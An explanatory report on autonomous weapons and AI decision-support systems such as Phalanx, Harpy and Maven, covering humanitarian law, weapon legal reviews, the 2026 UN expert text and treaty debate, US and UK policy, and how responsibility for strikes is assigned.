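# Autonomous and AI-enabled military systems: keeping them to human purposes and assigning responsibility for what they do

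## The systems, the people involved and what is asked of them

Autonomous and AI-enabled military systems are weapons and software that take over part of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. Some fire without a person approving the shot, while others propose a target for a person to accept or reject. Neither type is new. Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades, and decision-support software dates from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI. The newer systems use more machine learning and do a wider range of tasks, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave and to decide who is responsible for the result.

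An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Each works only as part of a human-machine system, meaning the people, software, sensors, weapons and procedures that together produce a military action.

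Artificial intelligence does not separate autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones. Some autonomous weapons contain none, as the Turkish news outlet Anews notes in an explainer, and a remotely operated drone can leave every targeting decision to its pilot. Wood and colleagues would like to keep the word "AI" out of the debate as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another.

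### Three systems in service

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a warship against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. *MK 15* (2021), a U.S. Navy fact file, describes a gun that searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The first ship received it in 1980. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds, and a crew under missile attack has little time to approve each burst. The limits on the gun are largely physical. It stays on its ship, covers only the innermost layer of the defence and reacts to tracks that behave like an attack.

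The current version also engages helicopters, drones and small boats. *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages it, so the same weapon can run with more or less human involvement. Its classification may depend more on what it can do than on how a crew runs it. The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons said in a United Nations transcript that the working description agreed there depends on what a system is capable of, not on its design purpose.

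Newer anti-drone guns belong to the same group, though not all are clearly autonomous. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, gives the example of the Bullfrog in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The US Marine Corps selected the system in July 2026. He says it aims firearms automatically, which doesn't settle whether a person or the system fires them.

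Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) and says that it searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. Its target profile, the sensor characteristics that the system treats as marking a target, is a radar's emissions. Whoever launches it chooses the place and time but not the particular radar, and may not know what stands next to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, considers this the central difficulty with autonomous weapons, because the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026). IAI also claims unmatched success in combat but gives no figures. Its brochure is decent evidence of what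 Harpy is meant to do, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds.

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to label drone footage. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes today's version as a command platform that uses satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. The platform then compares the available aircraft and munitions and presents a commander with options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, which built it, says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

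The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the pace of the 2026 US campaign against Iran at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, or one every three to five minutes around the clock. The figure covers the whole campaign, not just Maven's proposals, and many staff work in parallel, so we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on a single target. Still, the pace explains why people now question how well humans review targets, as well as whether they approve them.

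### The rules of attack, and why the differences matter

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the use of all these systems. Its three basic rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty (ICRC, 2017).

Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality, under Article 51 of the Protocol, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (text reproduced by the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked). The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians.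 Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces this duty to Article 57 and to customary law.

A strike on a military target can therefore still be unlawful, and according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, a breach may amount to a war crime. The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule refer to what the attacker could foresee at the time, so an attacker who has no idea what a weapon will hit cannot apply the rule.

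People apply these rules at different times with different systems. A commander using Maven sees a particular building or vehicle on the screen and can, given time and information, weigh that one attack. The planner who launches a Harpy has to make the judgement before launch, for every radar it might find. With Phalanx, the judgement comes when the crew switches the gun to automatic fire. It is easier on the open sea, where few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. On land, where RTX says the US Army uses the gun against rockets and mortar rounds, there may be homes beneath the line of fire.

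The legal category differs too. The ICRC treats autonomous weapons as weapons under IHL, which makes them subject to legal review. Article 36 of the Protocol requires the states bound by it to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. The ICRC says elsewhere that software that supplies a weapon with information is not itself an autonomous weapon where a human decides. A supplier or ministry can therefore find that a product with a large influence on who dies falls outside the category that attracts most scrutiny.

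Wood and colleagues argue that the main question about weapons with narrow, preset tasks is reliability, meaning how often they err and whether their users can predict the errors. For decision-support systems, they put more weight on the user. The way software presents a recommendation can lead people to accept it without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, and a system that nominates targets lets them hand over the most serious part of their judgement. They cite Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks individuals for possible attack using a risk score based on data such as phone records and changes of address. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

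The division understates one objection to autonomous weapons. The ICRC is concerned partly that nobody exercises judgement over a particular death, and a more reliable weapon would not remove that concern. The division is still useful for planning tests. A trial of Harpy can concentrate on the seeker, the target profile and the surroundings. A trial of Maven needs to measure both the accuracy of its detections and what tired or hurried people do with them, because the result depends on both.

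Advertised figures about a weapon often do not show how well it works. The South Korean manufacturer of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, has advertised an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between four and nine hours of film and doubt that this is enough. Converting the frames to hours of film is not quite fair, since a developer can choose still images for their variety, but the doubt is sound because the number of training images does not show how often the missile picks the wrong vehicle.

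### Whose decisions shape the outcome

Long before an attack, other people have limited what the commander and operator can see and do. Most programmes include the roles below, although one body may fill several of them and one role may involve hundreds of people.

| Person or body | What they decide | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Political authority | Whether to use force, to what end and within what general limits | Rules some attacks out before anyone plans them |
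| Buyer | What to demand of the supplier and what to accept on delivery | Determines which safeguards and records exist |
| Developer | Training data, model design, target profiles, default settings | Fixes what the software treats as a target |
| Integrator | How to connect software, sensors, weapons and screens | Can introduce delays or faults that no single component has |
| Tester | Which conditions to try and what counts as a failure | Sets the bounds of what later users can know |
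| Legal reviewer | Whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, and on what conditions | Can exclude certain targets, places or uses |
| Commander | Whether to use the system here, and with which mission parameters | Limits target types, area, duration and number of attacks |
| Operator | Whether to activate, approve, reject or stop | Often has the last chance to prevent a mistake |

Maven shows how these roles can be divided among many organisations. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own funding. His letter moved oversight from the intelligence agency that had run it to the Pentagon's AI office and gave future contracting to the Army. Palantir supplies the platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model that let users ask it questions. After the software was in service, Anthropic and the Pentagon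 fell out because the company would not accept the use of its model for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. They disagreed about which of the people in the table may set limits on use.

A strike in Syria shows how hard it can be to establish responsibility when several people and systems are involved. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, according to the survivor, who lost an arm. His two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

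An investigator would want to know more than which commander gave the order. They would also ask what the detector had been set to look for, whether the screen showed the detector's confidence, and what the commander had learned in training about its errors. The developer, the integrator and the tester have those answers. The case does not establish that the software made matters worse in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a companion investigation of US strikes in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had made targeting more precise, but it does not prove that the software caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes could have changed over the same period.

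### Four meanings of "responsible"

When Palantir says that humans remain responsible for approving targets, the word could mean any of several things, and they come apart in practice.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, given what one knew, should have known and could have done instead, whether or not a court or institution is involved. Accountability means that a person or body must explain what they did to someone entitled to question them, and face consequences if the explanation fails. Criminal liability means that a court can punish an individual, normally after proof that they committed a forbidden act or omission with a guilty state of mind. Civil liability is a duty to make good a harm, usually with money. It can fall on a company or a public body, usually needs less proof than a conviction, and in some areas of law requires no fault.

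Saying that a human was responsible for a strike doesn't establish who was responsible or in what sense. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher, and the truck turns out to be carrying farm workers. A week earlier, the supplier had sent an update, and a manager had skipped the repeat tests to save time. The commander must account for the strike to an inquiry even if he did everything his training required. If he honestly believed the truck was a launcher, he is unlikely to be convicted of deliberately attacking civilians. Much of the moral blame may belong to the manager, who never saw the target. The victims' families may have a civil claim against the supplier or the state, if a court will hear it.

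Governments widely support the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, but it is vague in the same way. In *Box V* (2026), its statement to the UN talks, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording of this principle. The principle rules out blaming the machine, but somebody still has to decide which human is responsible, to whom and in which of the four senses.

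### What is asked of a system, and how the demands connect

Fielding such systems involves three demands. First, a system should serve its prescribed purpose, meaning the result that authorised people have set for it and the limits they have put on how it may reach that result. Second, there should be evidence that it will do so in each configuration of use, meaning each combination of software version, settings, sensors, crew, environment, connected systems and enemy behaviour. Third, responsibility should be identifiable, meaning that one can name the person or body who must answer for each decision that shaped an outcome.

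States have agreed on nearly the same list. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair of the UN talks named human judgement and control, an understanding of anticipated effects, and measures on accountability when presenting the text that governments adopted in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties on which evidence and later investigation most depend.

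Each of the demands depends on the others. Testers need to know a system's purpose before they can judge its results. If Harpy hits the strongest radar signal in its area nine times out of ten, nobody can call that good or bad until someone has decided whether an airport's radar is off limits. Commanders in turn need test evidence to foresee what a system will do, because they cannot work it out in the field by inspecting a trained model. That evidence also goes out of date. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was considering models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to replace Anthropic's inside Maven, and results from the old configuration might not carry over to a new one. Poor test results also have no effect unless a named person has the authority to refuse or restrict the system.

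A person can fairly be held responsible only for effects they could foresee and limit. A commander who received an honest account of a weapon's error rate, and who could restrict its area and duration, cannot fairly object when an inquiry turns to him. He can if the account was false or he had no means of limiting the weapon. The ICRC's call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons rests on a similar connection. One of its officials described these to Al-Monitor (2026) as weapons whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force.

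The principle needs two qualifications. First, ignorance is not always an excuse. A commander who knows that nobody can predict what a weapon will do, but uses it in a town anyway, can be held responsible for that choice. Second, foresight matters most for moral blame and criminal guilt. A state or supplier can owe compensation for harm it did not foresee, and an official may have to explain that harm. Responsibility is hardest to assign when wrongful harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Some philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, while others deny that such a gap can arise.

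## Establishing what law and government policy require

To judge a military system, one has to know which standards apply to it and how binding each one is. Some are law, and a state that breaks them commits an international wrong. Others are orders that a defence ministry gives to its own staff and can change without anyone else's approval. The most detailed international text on autonomous weapons, which a UN expert group adopted in September 2026, is not binding.

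| Standard | Whom it binds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IHL rules on attacks | All parties to an armed conflict | Binding law, from treaties and custom |
| Legal review under Article 36 | States party to Additional Protocol I | Binding treaty duty, but each state decides how to perform it |
| UN expert group's elements (September 2026) | No one | Agreed material for a possible future instrument, some of which restates existing law |
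| US Directive 3000.09 | The US defence department | Internal policy, open to amendment and partial waiver |
| UK JSP 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Internal policy |

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state. The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, so a buyer cannot simply assume that the manufacturer's government has done the review. It begins at the study stage, when a design is still easy to change.

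More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of US positions published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, reports that American forces still conduct legal reviews of weapons under the Pentagon's own law-of-war rules. Lawyers disagree on whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to conduct these reviews. On the last day of the UN expert talks, Turkey said it understood that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations, and it refused to accept the group's wording as settled customary law, according to a UN transcript.

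A reviewer first checks for outright bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then considers whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft of what the UN experts later adopted, applied the same tests to autonomous weapons and also ruled out any system "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Few weapons fail in every setting, so the words "some or all circumstances" are important in practice because they allow a reviewer to clear a weapon for one use and refuse it for another. A radar-seeking munition like Harpy might pass for use against warships on the open sea but fail for use near a civilian airport, if its seeker cannot distinguish the two kinds of radar. Such a condition protects people only if the officer who plans the launch is told about it.

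Under Article 36, each state chooses who reviews its weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre do the work, and in the United States, lawyers in the military departments do it. Besides knowing the law, they need to know the weapon's intended use, its target profile, its error rates in different surroundings, how it behaves when it loses a signal, and what the operator will see. Much of this information has to come from the supplier. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) told delegates at a side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that procurement is the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If the purchase contract gives the state no right to test data, its lawyers may have to rely on the supplier's marketing material.

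Article 36 refers only to a "new" weapon and does not say how much a weapon must change before it needs another review. The December draft proposed that states review any change with a significant impact on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Retraining a detector to recognise another type of vehicle would clearly qualify. Moving an unchanged system from desert to city would probably qualify too if its effects there differ, though the draft's wording covers changes to the system more clearly than changes to its surroundings.

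This test can miss the combined effect of frequent software updates. A supplier might issue twelve small updates in a year, none of them significant alone, after which the weapon may attack things that its reviewers never considered. A ministry can guard against this by comparing each version with the one its lawyers last cleared, as well as with the previous version. The UN experts also had trouble with the threshold. On 3 September 2026 their chair said that words like "substantially" were unhelpfully vague and that his latest draft used "material" instead, but that word is hardly more precise.

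Few states are known to conduct these reviews. Researchers' counts over the past decade have found roughly twenty or fewer with an established procedure. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings or even disclose that they have a procedure. States have understandable military reasons for this secrecy, but it means outsiders can seldom tell whether a review was careful or a formality. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey went further to protect its industry, stating for the record that the final report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

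### The text that the UN experts adopted

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover specific weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons, but states have not agreed on one for autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging whether it would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years. On the last evening its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested stopping the clock, and the official date of adoption is 4 September 2026, although the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th.

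UNODA lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Earlier versions that are easy to mistake for it include the rolling text of December 2025 and the drafts of 7 July 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1) and 3 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1). The first press coverage is also a weak guide to the wording, since the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

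The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by its capability to identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The group discussed but did not adopt proposals to use design purpose or primary function as the test.

A second part of the characterisation excludes some attacks that would otherwise be covered. The chair explained that a system is covered when people give it only a category of targets and it decides which objects to attack, but not when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. For example, a missile sent to attack any tank in a valley is covered, but the same missile is not covered when its crew picks out a column of tanks and fires it at that column, even if the missile chooses which tank to hit.

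Ireland called this exclusion a loophole. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier that week, its delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. For example, a column that a crew identifies at noon may have left by three o'clock, and a line of civilian lorries may be on the same road. Brazil wanted the exclusion to refer to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and several others preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have made clear that a person had chosen every target in the group. The chair's recorded explanation narrows the loophole somewhat, but it doesn't limit how long the crew's choice of target remains valid.

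US policy reaches similar results using a different test. In a statement to the talks, the United States (2020) described a missile that can select and engage tanks. If an operator fires it at a tank they have identified, it is semi-autonomous; if they send it to loiter and find its own target, it can count as autonomous. The US category depends on how people use the weapon, while the UN text starts from capability and then exempts certain uses. The difference matters to a programme office during design, because a capability test can bring a weapon into scope before anyone has decided how to use it. The two approaches agree on older systems. In a later submission to the UN, the United States said it wrote its definition to describe weapons like Phalanx.

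South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the opening of the characterisation. Panama objected that the term "lethal" has no basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and their property from damage. The chair kept a compromise under which a system with the described capability is covered even if a particular use kills nobody.

The prohibition most relevant to testing bars the use of systems whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. That wording comes from the December draft. The July draft kept the rule, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions from the final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the rule as an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a state that rejects the UN text is still bound by the underlying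 duty.

Anticipating a weapon's effects and limiting them both matter, because a crew may be able to do only one. A crew may know exactly what a swarm of munitions will do but have no way to recall it once a convoy of refugees enters the area. Another crew may confine a weapon to one square kilometre without knowing what it will hit inside.

The adopted report requires enough human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and it specifies how people are to exercise them. The December draft called for a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks; a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters; and a means of deactivating it or making it neutralise itself. Commanders apply such limits mission by mission. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the measures on changing parameters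 and on deactivation.

It also asked them to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair, presenting the final report to a United Nations preparatory meeting a week later, spoke of "control and human judgment", a word order that leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Turkey has already put on record a narrow reading, under which the wording creates no standard beyond existing IHL, does not require constant direct human control, and permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

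The provisions on testing are based on the idea that people must be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The December draft would have required states to ensure, through testing, realistic simulation and training, that the people concerned do understand this. By 3 September the chair had softened the duty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records his explanation that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead make sure that a system's use and effects "can be understood". A state could meet the new requirement by providing a thorough manual, even if nobody in the unit had read it.

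The part on accountability begins with the widely shared principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The December draft also required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one of the accountability paragraphs to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. The final report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but the December wording on investigations may not have survived.

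### What the final report left out

The largest deletion, made before the last night, was a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have, and he removed the paragraph, suggesting that future negotiations might take it up. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia complained that the draft contained nothing on transfers or on the diversion of weapons to other users.

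The requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability lasted longer. The July draft applied them to a system's operation and functioning. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider certain words in the testing provisions to be agreed IHL terms with a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph, which he said mattered greatly to many others, and added explanations of the disputed concepts. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability that same day. All four terms were gone by the time the group adopted the report.

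Human Rights Watch reports that the text also lost its references to the design and development of weapons and its mention of ethical considerations, and that the duty to comply with international law in general was narrowed to international humanitarian law. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text but does not match each deletion to a delegation. Austria said that "a few delegations" made fundamental changes at the last minute but named none. These accounts support the claim that Russia and the United States pushed for a weaker text, but they don't establish which of them objected to a particular provision, such as traceability.

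Removing the four terms does not make unreliable weapons lawful. A commander still has to distinguish civilians from combatants and judge proportionality, and cannot do so with a weapon that behaves erratically. But the removal takes away a common vocabulary that buyers could have copied into contracts and reviewers into checklists. Each state will now decide for itself how reliable a weapon must be. Traceability is the most serious loss, because the rules of attack already imply some predictability but are much less explicit about recording what the software did.

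### The November conference and the argument over a treaty

The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its elements and decide on future work. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday the 21st, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement.

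The president of the UN conference, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", and it settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Over the next two years, an expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, with a binding protocol as one possibility. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument is "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC expressed regret at a missed opportunity.

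Counts of the states that support a treaty differ partly because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. In November, InfoCom put the number of states wanting binding rules at about 100. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported an October resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for the negotiation of an instrument, but voting for a resolution commits a government to less than declaring a position in the CCW does. None of these counts settles whether the CCW will adopt a treaty, because it works by consensus and a single party can block a text.

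Supporters of a treaty say existing law lacks necessary prohibitions on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants two added. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then but protected by the afternoon, and a weapon already searching for it may not detect the change. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this second restriction.

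Austria is more concerned with consistency. Its delegate warned that without common rules, many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve what three years of talks had left open. Brazil called the 3 September draft a "landing zone" and accepted its gaps, but wanted later work to fill them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year negotiating mandate to give the work a deadline.

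The opponents accept that autonomous weapons are subject to law. Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that IHL applies fully, that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. He added that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Turkey said that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement wherever it matters, that fixed standards would handicap forces whose adversaries ignore them, and that accountability rests with people throughout a weapon's life. It also doubts that one threshold could suit both a counter-drone gun under attack and a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026 its delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human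 judgement and care".

The claim that existing law suffices is strongest for the general prohibitions. An attack whose effects nobody can anticipate is already unlawful, so a treaty that repeated this would add little beyond clarity. But the claim is no objection to the ICRC's two proposals, which would forbid some things that the law now permits. Whether those proposals are worth adopting depends on whether autonomous weapons have realistic uses against people that carry no serious risk of illegality. A supporter of such weapons might point to a fenced military zone that civilians cannot enter. The ICRC would reply that a soldier who tries to surrender inside the fence is still protected, and that the weapon has to recognise that he is surrendering.

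Concern about adversaries can also be a reason to support a treaty. A state that binds itself alone may suffer for it, but a treaty is meant to bind its rivals too. Bangladesh made this case during the expert talks, describing arms control as a security calculation in which states restrict a weapon because they are safer without it. The calculation fails if a rival can cheat without being detected, and software is difficult to inspect. Two weapons that look identical may differ only in a setting that lets one of them fire without approval.

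If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. Russia has called other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty could be stricter and quicker to write, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the largest producers might well stay out.

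### American and British policy

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so the most detailed rules an officer or supplier meets are often national. US policy is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. A March 2026 paper by the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. The directive covers, but does not ban, weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted in another edition of that paper.

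The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate varies with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and the directive sets no number or test for it. US officials have explained that people can exercise this judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the standard more strictly, as a duty to keep people able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. It also warns that flexible human judgement can become a formality when targets arrive in large numbers.

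Other parts of the directive are easier to check. Weapons must undergo legal review, verification and realistic testing. According to an annotated edition from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, operators must have an interface they can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The 2023 update added a duty to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

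Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials in addition to the ordinary purchasing process. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve the weapon before formal development starts. Before forces receive it, the first two must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check whether the design, testing and plans for use satisfy the directive. Human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack are exempt, so a system like Phalanx would normally not need this approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

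A defence secretary can change all of this without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Under the strategy, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09, judging by the date the Congressional Research Service gave for the directive two months later. It may still affect the directive indirectly, if officials begin to treat a senior review or a long test programme as one of the barriers.

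In its dispute with Anthropic over contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models. Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. A supplier that relies on such a reference should check whether the contract fixes the policy as of the date of signing. If it does not, the department could loosen the supplier's safeguard by revising its own directive.

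The United States has also stepped back from voluntary international commitments. It was among more than 60 governments that endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but it declined to join the 35 that signed the next declaration, at a summit in Spain. China signed neither document, Hiebert reports. The declarations are not binding, but staff at a ministry that has signed one can cite it when they object to a purchase.

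Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including both weapons and decision-support software. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they build or buy.

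Ministry policy, set out in JSP 936, requires a British programme to address reliability and understanding, even though the UN experts dropped reliability and explainability from their text. The programme must also pass a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because Britain is a party to the protocol. The ministry can revise JSP 936 whenever it chooses, but it cannot exempt itself from Article 36.

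## Stating the purpose and setting limits on the system

The rules of attack apply to people rather than machines. A weapon's software can only compare sensor readings with values that someone has entered or with patterns it has learned from examples, so anyone who wants a weapon to serve a purpose has to restate it as sizes, speeds, signals, places and times. This usually takes five steps, and different people are in charge of each. A hypothetical gun that guards a military airfield against drones can illustrate them.

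| Step | Who usually takes it | What it might be for the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Government | Keep supply flights running without drawing a neighbouring country into the war |
| Commander's intent | Senior commander | Protect the aircraft and fuel on the ground, and leave civilian flights alone |
| Rules of engagement | Higher headquarters, with legal advisers | Fire only at aircraft that commit a hostile act or show hostile intent |
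| Target profile | Developer, sometimes with changes by the armed forces | A drone-sized object below 300 metres, flying at 15 to 60 metres a second, with no identification signal |
| Mission parameters | Commander and operator | Within 3 kilometres of the runway, from dusk to dawn, at most two attacks before a person resets the gun |

Commander's intent is a short statement of the result a commander wants and why, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. Rules of engagement are orders on when military units may use force, and are often stricter than the law.

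Each step leaves something out. The government in the example would rather lose a fuel truck than shoot down a neighbour's aircraft, but a commander who hears only "protect the airfield" doesn't know that. The rules of engagement then omit most of the reasons behind them. A sentry who knows those reasons may hold fire even when the rules permit a shot, because the shot would do more harm than good. The target profile replaces a judgement about hostility with a list of measurements. Finally, the mission parameters reflect what the commander believed about the surroundings at dusk, and they stay the same even if a civilian helicopter changes its route at midnight.

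The gun receives only the last two rows of the table. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss British doctrine that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which they point out no existing or foreseeable weapon can do. They add that knowing a weapon's rules is not enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on its surroundings, especially in a city. One version of Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, so its planner's picture of the area may be nine hours old when it attacks.

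### A profile in place of a judgement

The largest loss comes with the target profile. "Hostile" describes what somebody intends to do with an aircraft, and no sensor can observe an intention. The underlying legal category is no easier to detect. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Radar can measure an object's location and sometimes gives good evidence of its nature, but it cannot measure purpose, use or military advantage.

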